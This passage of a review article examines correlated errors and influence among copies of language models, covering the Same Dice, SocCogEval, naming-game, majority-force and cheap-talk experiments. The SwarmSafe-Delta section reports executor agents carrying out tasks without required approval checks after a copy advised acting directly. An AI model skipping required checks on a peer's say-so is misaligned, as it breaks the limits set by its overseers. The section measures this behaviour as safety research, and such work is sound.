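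Making the sampling more random did little to reduce the shared error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four of the models, answers to the same question became more than four times as spread out, but the variance of the models' average errors across questions fell by only 3 to 4%.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, looked at whether answers were right or wrong. They used existing records in which two Llama 3 models answered each maths problem 10,000 times. Whether one answer was right correlated with whether another answer to the same problem was right at between 0.41 and 0.61, depending on the model and the set of problems. They divide such a correlation into

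ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b)ρ_w

where ρ_b comes from differences between problems, and ρ_w from anything else that makes answers within one session alike. For example, ρ_w would be above zero if all the copies in a session had a hidden instruction that copies in other sessions lacked.

To measure ρ_w, Bay and Yearick used five sessions in which a small Llama model answered each of 500 problems 256 times. They measured how much its success rate on each problem varied between sessions and subtracted the variation expected from random sampling. This gave 0.0007 for ρ_w and 0.402 for ρ_b. Almost all of the correlation therefore came from differences between problems, with little sign of a common factor that changed from session to session. The test would not detect a factor that was the same in all five sessions.

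### Correlated wrong answers

Two copies that are both wrong may still give different answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure how often two models give the same wrong answer. They sampled 38 models and configurations five times on every question in ten benchmarks. Let c_iq(a) be the number of times model i gave answer a to question q, n_iq the number of its answers that the software could read, and y_q the correct answer. The rate of correlated wrong answers is

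CWA_ij = Σ_q Σ_{a ≠ y_q} c_iq(a) c_jq(a) / Σ_q [n_iq n_jq − c_iq(y_q) c_jq(y_q)]

This rate is the number of answer pairs that match on a wrong answer, divided by the number of pairs in which at least one answer is wrong. Suppose D is correct, one model answers B three times, C once and D once, and the other answers B twice, C once and D twice. Of the 25 possible pairs, 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 match on a wrong answer. Both answers are right in 2 pairs, which leaves 23, so the rate is 7/23 ≈ 0.30.

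Some of these matches would occur by chance. If p_i and p_j are the proportions of wrong answers from each model, the expected rate is

CWA_exp = h × p_i p_j / (p_i + p_j − p_i p_j)

The fraction is the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, if they err independently. The factor h is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match, which Tieman and Markou estimate from the other 36 models. If one wrong option tempts most models, h is high. The corrected score is

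κ = (CWA − CWA_exp) / (1 − CWA_exp)

A score of zero means that the pair matches no more often than this baseline predicts.

The correction doesn't fully remove the effect of difficult questions. Suppose neither model errs on half the questions, which are easy, and each independently errs 80% of the time on the other half. Each is then wrong 40% of the time overall. If their answers match half the time when both are wrong, the expected rate is 0.5 × 0.16/0.64 = 0.125. But both models' errors fall on the hard questions, so the actual rate is 0.16/0.48 ≈ 0.33 and κ is about 0.24. The models appear to have something in common beyond chance, even though they err independently on each question. Tieman and Markou note that their measure combines how often models fail together with how often they choose the same wrong answer.

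They report results only for the 703 pairs of different models or configurations. To see whether more closely related pairs fail together more often, they also compared the models' free-text answers to 100 other prompts by compressing them together, because texts with common patterns then take up less space. After allowing for how often each byte occurred, the average κ was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among those with the least similar. The association had the same direction on all ten benchmarks after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Similarity of meaning alone made almost no difference, with an average κ of 0.141 among the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 among the most distant.

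The same five answers per question could also give an agreement rate for copies of one model, as long as no answer is paired with itself. In the example above, the first model's five answers form 10 pairs, 3 of which match on B, so the rate is 0.30. Including each answer's match with itself would raise it to 10/24 ≈ 0.42. The baseline would then have to come from the other 37 models.

Tieman and Markou compared repeated answers from one model in the free-text data, using a measure of distance in meaning, where zero is identical. The average distance within a model was 0.197, while distances between models ranged from 0.159 to 0.388. So some pairs of different models wrote answers at least as close in meaning as a typical model's repeated answers. This does not show whether the models would make the same mistakes.

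### Related and unrelated models

Kim and colleagues studied a much larger group of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and one from the AI company Hugging Face. Among 71 models on HELM, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices. The random rate is lower there because most of the questions had ten options.

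Random choice is a weak baseline, however. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of wrong answers and the others 15% each, two models that choose independently will match 53.5% of the time. Part of the gap between 60% and 33% could therefore come from tempting options.

Kim and colleagues found that related models agreed more. On Hugging Face, after they controlled for accuracy and other features, having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6 points. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Their regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. The most extreme pair, two related Llama models, matched on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič,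 who tested only 15 models, could not detect a higher correlation within model families.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

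Some of the answers may have been in the training data, because the models were newer than many of the events. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. Without these questions, the correlations were between 0.76 and 0.82. The rule would miss leaked questions that the models answered less confidently, and it selects questions partly by the size of the errors.

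The definition of the error is a bigger problem, because the same outcome enters both models' errors and can make the errors correlate even if the forecasts don't. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters give probabilities that average 0.5, have a standard deviation of 0.2, and are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes. Their errors correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86, which is higher than any of Spiro's figures. An analyst could avoid this by correlating the forecasts separately for questions that resolved as yes and questions that resolved as no. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, but a constant bias does not affect a correlation.

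Neither Kim and colleagues nor Spiro had more than one answer from each model to each question, so their data cannot show how much more alike two copies of one model would have been.

### Difficult questions and flawed answer keys

Differences in question difficulty make errors correlate even between models with nothing else in common. Suppose two models each answer easy questions correctly 90% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, and half the questions are easy. The variance of the success probability is 0.09 and the variance of each model's result is 0.24, so the two models' results correlate at 0.375. Comparing copies of one model with other models on the same questions shows how much of the copies' correlation is specific to that model.

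A flawed answer key has a similar effect, because every copy's error includes the same mistake in the key. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's Science Olympiad questions, the key recorded only the power of ten. If the true answer was 7 million, the key listed 1 million, and every copy that answered 7 million was scored as 0.85 orders of magnitude too high. In their main set, an audit flagged possible key errors in 5.5% of the questions. Removing these questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so the key was not the main source of the correlation.

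The way a question is presented can also lead many copies to make the same mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed data from 53 participants in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers per question. On 28% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question, meaning that at least 80% of the answers agreed and at most 30% were right. Those mistakes persisted across different prompts, but an average of only about 2.5 participants ran each combination of question and condition, and they may have shared code.

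Ding then changed the order of the options on 48 questions. The most common answer kept the same content across orders on 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever its content. Some of the agreement between copies therefore came from seeing the options in the same order.

Even agreement between models from different companies may reflect the questions. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, or 67%. Each model's general preference for certain letters would have produced 31% agreement. But on one question, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models in the comparison chose D, while the answer key listed B. Ding concedes that some of these questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

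### A shared identifier in the context

Copies can also share a detail that nobody meant to give them. *The Same Dice* is a self-published experiment from November 2026 by Artificial Wasteland, a project that instances of Claude build. It used 320 fresh instances of one Claude model, in eight groups of forty, that could not communicate with each other. In one group, each instance had to pick a number from 1 to 100 that few of the others would pick. Eighteen of the forty picked 60, and about 22% of all pairs in the group matched, compared with the 1% expected from random choices.

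According to Artificial Wasteland, most of these instances looked for a source of randomness in their context, found a session identifier that was the same for all of them, and calculated a number from it by hand. If this is right, the common cause included both the context and the weights. Copies with different identifiers could have arrived at different numbers, and a different model might have calculated a different number from the same identifier.

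Other groups had a private token, a name, a shuffled list or access to tools. Each group gave between 31 and 35 different numbers, about as many as forty random draws would give on average (33.1). That fits the explanation but does not prove it, because each addition gave the instances a new source of variation and left the shared identifier in place. Telling instances that their surroundings were shared did not spread out their answers, and nine said 58 and nine said 86.

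The account of how the copies chose also relies partly on their own descriptions, which may be inaccurate. A direct test would vary only the identifier. The experimenter would run many pairs of isolated copies, giving the two copies the same random identifier in some pairs and separate random identifiers in the others. If the identifier caused the matches, the copies' numbers would correlate only in the pairs that shared an identifier.

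## Experiments that switch interaction on and off

An experimenter can measure what interaction adds by running the same model on the same prompts with and without a channel and comparing how closely the copies agree. In the game with two framings, this comparison would attribute only 0.09 of the correlation to the message, because the overlap remains without it.

Switching on interaction often changes several things at once. A copy that talks to others for many rounds reads their messages, but it also writes a lot itself and ends up with a much longer context. To find out what the other copies contributed, the experimenter needs a control that includes everything except their messages.

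### SocCogEval

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) presents a test called SocCogEval. Each run has eight copies of one model with the same system prompt and sampling settings. The main model was the open-weight Qwen3-122B-FP8.

The copies act as a committee that divides a budget among five areas. In the Greenfield scenario, they have $10 million for community grants. In the Riverton scenario, they have $5 million to help a company and its workers adapt to AI. Four copies get private brief A and four get private brief B, and the two briefs favour different priorities. In Greenfield, for example, brief A has data about education, and brief B has data about wellbeing, green space and mental health.

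The copies then talk for 30 rounds. Each round has four conversations of six turns, each between two copies from the same group of four. After each round, software extracts notes from the conversations and makes them available to the copies later.

Before and after the 30 rounds, each copy completes the BFI-10, a ten-question personality test that has nothing to do with budgets. The test gives scores from 1 to 5 for five traits, such as extraversion. A copy's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its scores:

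drift = Σ over traits of |score after − score before|

Each run's result is the average drift of its eight copies. The table gives the average over runs:

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Drift in Greenfield | Drift in Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs and interaction | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Briefs and solo writing | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Interaction only | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
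| Neither | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

In another condition, all eight copies had brief A and could talk to any of the others. Because this condition changed both the briefs and who could talk to whom, Zheng and colleagues draw no conclusion from it about the effect of the network.

The main comparison is between copies with both briefs and interaction and copies with briefs only. Interaction raised drift by 0.917 in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton, or about 0.18 points per trait in each.

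Copies in the same run can affect each other, so Zheng and colleagues count each run as one observation. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into a group of eight and a group of five. If interaction had no effect, all of them would be equally likely. In Greenfield, only the actual division gives a difference as large as the one observed (p = 0.0008), and in Riverton, five divisions do (p = 0.0039).

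Copies given only briefs also drifted, because the software drew their answers at random. Zheng and colleagues therefore repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero, using the saved contexts. Copies given only briefs then gave the same scores both times. Interacting copies still drifted, by 1.227 in Greenfield and 1.094 in Riverton, which random sampling alone can't explain.

The effect was much weaker in some other models. In tests with the same numbers of runs, interaction raised drift by 1.645 and 1.289 in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but by only 0.112 and 0.003 in GPT-4.1-mini. Zheng and colleagues did not preregister the personality test as their main outcome, and other outcomes gave mixed results. For instance, interaction made copies less likely to switch to a majority's answer in Riverton but had almost no effect in Greenfield.

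### Copies that write alone

In the solo condition, each copy had the same brief and memory software but no partner. Each round, it wrote three private texts, first reasoning about the budget, then reconsidering that reasoning from another angle, and finally stating its preferred allocation. The instructions prohibited it from addressing or imagining another person. Over 30 rounds, the condition took 720 calls to the model, equal to the number of turns in the conversations.

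Compared with briefs only, solo writing raised drift by 0.688 in Greenfield and 0.713 in Riverton, about three quarters of the increase seen with interaction. Drift was higher with interaction than with solo writing, by 0.230 and 0.200, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39).

Thirty rounds of conversation therefore caused more drift than no activity at all. But the experiment does not establish whether messages from other copies added anything to the drift a copy would have shown by writing alone. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference run from −0.028 to 0.484 in Greenfield and from −0.100 to 0.514 in Riverton, so the true figure could be zero or more than half the effect of interaction.

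The solo runs measure how much drift occurs without partners. They don't show that three quarters of the drift in conversations came from each copy's own writing, because a partner's messages and a copy's own private reasoning may each be enough to cause most of the drift.

The conditions were also imperfectly matched. The number of calls was the same, but Zheng and colleagues had not recorded how much text the interacting copies produced. They ran the solo condition only on the main model, so it is unknown how much of the effect in other models depends on having partners.

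### Drift and agreement

Drift measures how much a copy's answers change over time, not whether copies agree with each other. Suppose two copies start with the same extraversion score. If both scores rise by 1 point, the copies still agree. If one score rises by 1 point and the other falls by 1 point, the scores are 2 points apart. The average drift is 1 point in both cases.

Zheng and colleagues also compared how much the average drift varied between runs, rather than between copies within a run. The variance with interaction was 0.47 times the variance with briefs only in Greenfield's runs, and 4.11 times in Riverton's. These ratios are very imprecise. Even if the true variances were equal and the run averages were normally distributed, 95% of experiments with eight runs in one condition and five in the other would give ratios between 0.18 and 9.1.

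The within-run correlation measures whether copies in the same run drift by similar amounts:

| | Briefs and interaction | Briefs only |
|---|---|---|
| Greenfield | −0.079 | 0.129 |
| Riverton | 0.034 | 0.043 |

The highest of the four figures comes from copies that never interacted, and all four could be due to chance. If there were no true correlation, an estimate from five runs of eight copies would have a standard error of about 0.09.

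For runs of eight copies, Ogburn's formula for the effective sample size divides the number of copies by a design factor of 1 + 7ρ. A correlation ρ of 0.129 gives a factor of 1.91, so the 40 copies in Greenfield that had only briefs would provide as much information as 21 independent ones. Zheng and colleagues use this figure to show how far treating copies as independent might overstate the evidence, but interaction cannot have caused the correlation. Counting each run of interacting copies as one observation is still sensible, because any copy can affect the others even when eight runs are too few to detect a correlation.

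Even a high within-run correlation in drift would not prove that copies agree, because they could drift equally far in opposite directions. A better test would keep the signs of the changes and check whether copies from the same run changed more similarly than copies from different runs.

The experiment's closest measure of agreement is the overlap in the vocabulary that copies used to describe their views. Zheng and colleagues subtracted the overlap between copies in different groups from the overlap between copies in the same group. Between rounds 5 and 30, this difference rose from 0.059 to 0.087 in Greenfield and from 0.040 to 0.067 in Riverton for interacting copies with briefs. It stayed flat or fell for copies that wrote alone. Members of the interacting groups therefore became more alike relative to the other group, though part of the increase came from vocabulary they picked up in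 their conversations. Zheng and colleagues devised the measure after the experiment and present it only as a description.

Extraversion and neuroticism scores rose in all eight interacting runs in Greenfield, although copies in different runs had no contact. The same weights apparently responded to similar conversations in similar ways. Interaction within runs can therefore create similarities between copies in different runs.

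Liu (2026), in *Boundary_Sync*, also measured change within each agent. Five GPT-4o agents, each with its own persona, repeatedly gave probabilities for five categories related to gender stereotypes. In some runs, each agent received a message containing its own previous answer, the average of the other agents' answers, and instructions on how much weight to give each. Liu measured the distance between each agent's previous answer and its new one, after any blending with the others' answers. With messages, this distance was 0.803 times as large as in a baseline without communication.

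When irrelevant Wikipedia text replaced the others' answers, the distance did not fall, so extra text alone doesn't explain the result. But the message also reminded each agent of its own earlier answer, which the agent may then repeat. Liu did not run a control with only the agent's own answer and the weighting instruction, and therefore calls the reduction an upper bound on social influence. Comparing agents with each other is more informative. In a smaller set of runs, the similarity between agents' answers was above 0.97 with messages and between 0.55 and 0.81 without them.

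### When interaction lowers agreement

Copies often communicate so that they can do different things. Suppose two coding agents, A and B, choose between two bugs, and each picks the more obvious one with probability 0.9. If they are isolated, they choose the same bug 82% of the time. Now suppose A announces its choice, and B deliberately takes the other bug in half the runs and chooses as before in the rest. They then choose the same bug only 41% of the time.

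The copies' common tendency adds 82 percentage points of agreement, and the message removes 41, leaving 41. Shares of this total would be 200% and −100%, which make little sense, as in the earlier game when B sometimes did the opposite of A. If B always avoided A's bug, the total would be zero and the shares would be undefined.

The same problem arises with the drift in SocCogEval. In Greenfield, copies with both briefs and interaction drifted 0.492 more than copies with neither. If one adds the briefs first, they contribute −0.425 (−86% of the increase) and interaction contributes 0.917 (186%). If one adds interaction first, it contributes 1.225 and the briefs contribute −0.733. The negative effect of the briefs alone is uncertain, because it was not statistically significant and only three runs had neither briefs nor interaction.

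Interaction can also raise agreement between some copies and lower it between others. In Greenfield, interaction widened the gap between the budgets of copies with different briefs by 7.1 percentage points for education and 6.1 for infrastructure, while the wording of copies in the same group became more alike. An average over all pairs of copies could hide both changes.

### A feed of other agents' posts

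Usman and Williamson (2026) simulated a social network in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*. In each trial, 12 agents with different personas but the same underlying model debated a platform policy question, such as whether to label AI-generated content. They wrote short posts over six rounds and voted on each other's posts. In the feed condition, each agent saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. In the control condition, agents saw only the topic.

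The researchers preregistered the experiment and ran 448 trials, half of which tested the feed. They paired each feed trial with a control trial that used the same model, topic and random seed. They measured the similarity of the agents' final posts on a scale from 0 to 1, giving more weight to words that appeared in few posts. The feed raised similarity by 0.0082 in the core panel of four small models (95% confidence interval 0.0043 to 0.0121) and by 0.0109 in a second panel of three larger models.

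The effect is small, but it appeared in both panels and on all four topics. Gemma 4 E4B was the only model in which similarity fell, and the drop was slight. The feed was a secondary part of the experiment, and the researchers did not adjust its p-values for the number of outcomes examined. The other half of the trials tested the primary question, whether hostile posts from four accounts persuade agents more than the same number from one account, and there was no reliable difference.

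More similar wording does not mean the agents held the same opinions. Usman and Williamson also tracked how often agents kept a view that differed from the one the hostile accounts promoted in matching trials. The feed lowered this rate by 3.9 percentage points in the core panel, mostly because of one model. The result for the larger models was inconclusive.

The control leaves several explanations open. Usman and Williamson note that the feed both exposed agents to others' posts and ranked those posts by likes. A condition with posts in random order would separate these effects. Control agents also had less text in their context, so another condition could replace the posts with unrelated text of the same length, as Liu did.

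The comparison also does not show how much any two agents influenced each other. Suppose agents A and B both read a post by agent C and adopt one of its phrases. Their posts become more similar, but neither affected the other. C influenced both agents, and its post is a common cause of the similarity between them. Switching off the feed removes both the influence of one agent on another and common causes like C's post, so the experiment measures the effect of the feed as a whole.

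### Group feedback as a channel

Agents can influence each other without seeing what the others wrote. In Riedl (2025), *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't know the size of the group or the other guesses.

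The feedback is a channel because each guess affects the total. For example, if the target is 250 and nine agents' guesses add up to 240, a tenth guess of 5 makes the total too low and a guess of 15 makes it too high, so the tenth agent can change the feedback that everyone receives. If the other nine guesses added up to 100, no guess it could make would change the feedback, so it would have no influence that round.

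The feedback is also a common cause, because every agent receives the same message and may react in the same way. Reacting identically is a disadvantage in this game. Ten agents that always guess the same number can only reach totals divisible by ten, so for any other target they swing between too high and too low. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue more generally in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that perfectly cloned parts of a system can provide only redundant information.

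Riedl tested 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. Agents received only the game's instructions in the first condition, personas as well in the second, and in the third also an instruction to think about what the others might do. The main analysis looked for synergy, which is information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses provide together but neither provides alone. To see how much synergy would arise by chance, Riedl shuffled the data to break the links between agents or between rounds. About 32% of groups had significantly more synergy than the shuffled data.

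Agents that only follow the same feedback could produce such patterns too. As a stricter test, Riedl simulated agents that each narrow their guess from the feedback without considering the others, and subtracted their behaviour from the real data. When the analysis sorted guesses into three size ranges, only the groups told to think about others still had significant synergy (p = 0.025, compared with 0.896 and 0.999 in the other conditions).

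This is weak evidence, because the result depends on the method. When Riedl instead subtracted each agent's trend over time, the same groups had no significant synergy (p = 0.991), while the groups in the other two conditions did. Riedl attributes this to sparse data. The conditions also did not differ significantly in the share of groups that found the target.

Riedl assigned the instructions at random, so the experiment can show their effect. But every group received live feedback, so estimating the effect of feedback requires comparisons with shuffled or simulated data. A more direct test would give some groups recorded feedback from another group with the same target. All agents in a group would still receive the same messages, but their guesses would no longer affect each other.

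### From weak preferences to consensus

Copies with little or no initial preference can end up in complete agreement. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had populations of 24 agents play a naming game. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent saw its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a population.

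For three of the four models, the populations agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds; the fourth, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer. Two isolated agents that pick among ten letters at random agree only 10% of the time, so interaction produced most of this consensus. When agents could instead choose from the whole alphabet, the populations always settled on A. But individual agents already strongly preferred A in their first choice, so many of them would have agreed without interacting.

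Some letters won more often than others even for models whose first choices showed no significant preference. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters. In the case they report in detail, the letters were M and Q, and agents had no significant preference in their first two interactions. Agents almost always kept a letter that had just succeeded and switched after a failure. By the third interaction, their choices were no longer symmetric. After one history of two failures, agents chose M 84.8% of the time, but when M and Q were swapped in that history, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

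As one letter became more common, choosing it succeeded more often, and agents chose it even more. A preference too weak to detect in the first choices could also have contributed, since interaction amplifies such preferences in the researchers' theoretical model.

This limits what testing isolated copies on a first prompt can show. Suppose M wins in 80% of populations. Two agents from populations that have never had contact will then use the same letter 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, even though their first choices would have matched only 50% of the time. The extra agreement arises because their identical weights respond to similar histories in the same way, but it appears only after each agent has interacted with others in its own population. Over many runs, the final choices of agents in the same population correlate perfectly, while those of agents in different populations are uncorrelated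 because each population settles on its letter independently.

Ashery and colleagues also intervened on some outputs. After a population had agreed on a letter, they added agents that always used the other letter. With enough of these agents, the whole population switched. It took fewer of them to overturn the letter that had been less likely to win. Because the researchers fixed what the added agents did, a common cause cannot explain the switch.

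In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, each agent starts with one of two arbitrary opinions, assigned at random. The software then picks one agent at a time, shows it everyone else's current opinion, and asks it to choose again. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and that their prompts never told them to agree or follow the majority.

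Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion was approximately

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The researchers call β the majority force. At β = 0, agents ignore each other and choose at random. If 60% of the group holds the first opinion, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 0.5 then chooses that opinion 55% of the time, so the majority shrinks. An agent with β = 3.75 chooses it 82% of the time, so the majority grows. In a large group, a small majority tends to grow only if β is above 1.

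Full agreement requires a stronger force. When everyone else agrees, an agent still chooses the other opinion with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters on average. This number falls below one when β exceeds (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also fell as groups grew. Agreement became very unlikely above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. A correlation measured in a small group may therefore not hold in a larger one. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the formula because its agents tended to go against small majorities, so the channel reduced agreement in that range.

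The formula also explains why switching off a channel can have a much larger effect than changing one agent's output. If β is 1.5, a large group settles at m ≈ 0.86 or −0.86, so about 93% of agents hold the majority opinion. Over many runs, in which each opinion wins equally often, any two agents correlate at 0.86² ≈ 0.74. Without the channel, the correlation would be zero. But changing one agent's opinion in a group of 50 shifts m by only 0.04, which changes the probability of another agent's next choice by less than 1 percentage point. The agents correlate strongly because they follow the same majority, but each contributes very little to it.

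## Experiments that change one message

Switching off a channel removes every message and everything the copies would have done in response. To measure the effect of a single message, an experimenter can run the copies until one has written it and then save the state of the whole system. The experimenter continues from that state several times, changing only what the receiving copy reads each time, and compares that copy's outputs.

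### Real, hidden and placebo messages

Every continuation has the same prompt, the same history and the same earlier work by the sender. Common causes are therefore constant, and only the message and random sampling can make the outputs differ. What a comparison estimates depends on what the receiver gets instead of the real message:

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Real message minus no message | The whole effect of delivering the message at that point |
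| Placebo minus no message | The effect of receiving some text in that format |
| Real message minus placebo | The effect of the message's content |
| Real message minus one the receiver wrote itself | What a separate sender adds |

A placebo message has the same format as the real message and a similar length, but no useful information. It is needed because extra text can change a model's output whatever the text is about. For example, any message from a colleague might make an agent more likely to act instead of waiting. The placebo has this effect too, so subtracting its result from the real message's result leaves the effect of the content. In mediation analysis terms, all four comparisons concern only the influence that passes through the message, because the sender's own output never changes.

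### SwarmSafe-Delta

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) used this design to test whether messages lead agents to break rules. The sender and receiver ran on the same model with the same settings, so they were copies in different roles. In teams of four, two specialists and a coordinator worked on a task, and the coordinator sent a recommendation to an executor. In teams of two, a planner wrote the recommendation.

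The executor then chose one of three actions: check a requirement, such as an approval, before carrying out the task; carry out the task without checking; or do nothing. Software ran the chosen action in two versions of the task, one where the requirement was met and one where it was not. Carrying out the task when the requirement was not met counted as a violation.

Zhu ran 48 tasks five times on each of four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 4 Maverick, which gave 960 cases per team size. In these tasks, the executor could check the requirement without help. In 12 further tasks, it could finish safely only with information from the message. The differences below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

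| Outcome | Real | Placebo | Hidden | Real minus placebo | Real minus hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, two agents | 31.7% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 27.0 (24.5 to 29.5) | 30.7 (28.9 to 32.6) |
| Violations, four agents | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 16.4 (13.1 to 19.5) | 20.3 (18.2 to 22.4) |
| Safe completion, information only in the message | 88.7% | 22.1% | 14.6% | 66.7 (62.5 to 71.3) | 74.2 (66.7 to 81.2) |

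The last row shows that the method can detect useful content. Zhu built those tasks to depend on the message, so the result doesn't indicate how often messages help in practice.

In teams of four, the placebo alone raised violations by about 4 points. When the requirement was met, it also raised the success rate from 55.9% to 65.9%. Text with no useful information evidently made the executor more willing to act. Without the placebo for comparison, about a fifth of the 20.3 points would have looked like an effect of the content.

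In a follow-up, Zhu sorted 959 of the coordinators' messages by what they recommended. In 713 cases, the coordinator advised checking first. The executor never committed a violation after reading this advice, but did so in 39 of the same cases when it read neutral text instead. In 219 cases, the coordinator advised acting directly. The executor committed a violation in 218 of these cases with the message and in 21 with neutral text. So although the two copies had identical weights, the executor made the coordinator's mistake without the message only about 10% of the time, which means that nearly all of their agreement on these mistakes came from the message.

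Claude Sonnet 5 never advised acting directly, and its messages had no effect on violations. Qwen3 Next advised acting directly in 78 of 240 cases, and its messages raised violations by 31.7 points compared with neutral text. Each model received only its own messages, so it is unclear whether Qwen mainly gave worse advice or was more likely to follow it. Passing each model's messages to the other models would separate these two explanations.

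The results for individual cases are less reliable than the averages. Masking the message removed 209 of the 218 violations, but 31 new violations appeared in other cases, for a net fall of 178. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the executor's action differed across three identical runs in 14 of a subset of 192 cases.

### Seven versions of one message

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* separates a message's content from its apparent author. Two copies of a small open-weight model played ten rounds of a game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In half the games, each copy sent the other a short, non-binding message before every round. Messages reduced the rate at which a copy switched its action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%, averaged over four models, four games and six ways of describing each game.

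This measures how consistent each copy is, not whether the copies agree. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two copies chose the same action in 67% of rounds without messages and 80% with them. But the correlation in the same data rose only from 0.33 to 0.34, and it fell in two of the other three games. Copies cooperated in 59% of rounds without messages and 82% with them, so their actions would have matched more often with messages even if they had chosen independently.

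The researchers then took 38,400 decisions from games with messages and replayed each one with seven versions of the latest message. Everything earlier in the history stayed the same. They recorded the probability p_t that the copy would choose a given action in round t, and calculated the probability that its choices in two consecutive rounds would differ:

p_t(1 − p_{t+1}) + (1 − p_t)p_{t+1}

The table gives the reduction in this probability, in percentage points, compared with deleting the message. A negative figure means more switching.

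| What the copy read | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, labelled as its own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Its own message, labelled as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Irrelevant text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |
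| No message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated effect of the message's content depends heavily on the placebo. The irrelevant text used as a placebo stated simple facts, such as that grass is green. For Qwen, the content of the partner's message reduces switching by 5.6 points relative to the unlabelled placebo and by 21.1 points (95% confidence interval 20.0 to 22.2) relative to the labelled one. The labelled version matches the real message's format better, but it isn't neutral, since it increased switching in all four models. This may be because a partner that talks about grass before a strategic choice seems unpredictable.

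For Qwen, the label also mattered more than which copy had written the message. Its own message stabilised its play as much as its partner's did, provided the prompt labelled it as the partner's. This is plausible because two copies with nearly the same history probably write similar messages.

### Fixed and regenerated histories

Messages reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 percentage points over whole games, but its partner's latest message had almost no effect in the replays. These results are compatible because a replay keeps the earlier messages and the actions that followed them in the history, and Granite was already switching only about 18% of the time in those games.

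A copy might follow its partner's message in round 1 and then repeat its own previous action in every later round. Deleting the message in round 5 would change nothing, but deleting all the messages could change every round. A replay with a fixed history measures the effect of one message on the next output. To measure the effect of communication over the whole game, an experimenter has to regenerate everything that follows the change, including the partner's replies. The resulting difference can be attributed to the whole exchange, but not to any single message.

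A message's effect can also depend on the history before it. In another set of replays, the researchers varied the partner's last action and its current message. When Gemma's partner had last chosen the first of the two actions, a self-interested message led to 11.9 points more switching than a cooperative one. When the partner had last chosen the other action, the self-interested message led to 24.3 points less switching than the cooperative one. An effect measured on one set of histories may therefore not hold once the message has changed what happens next.

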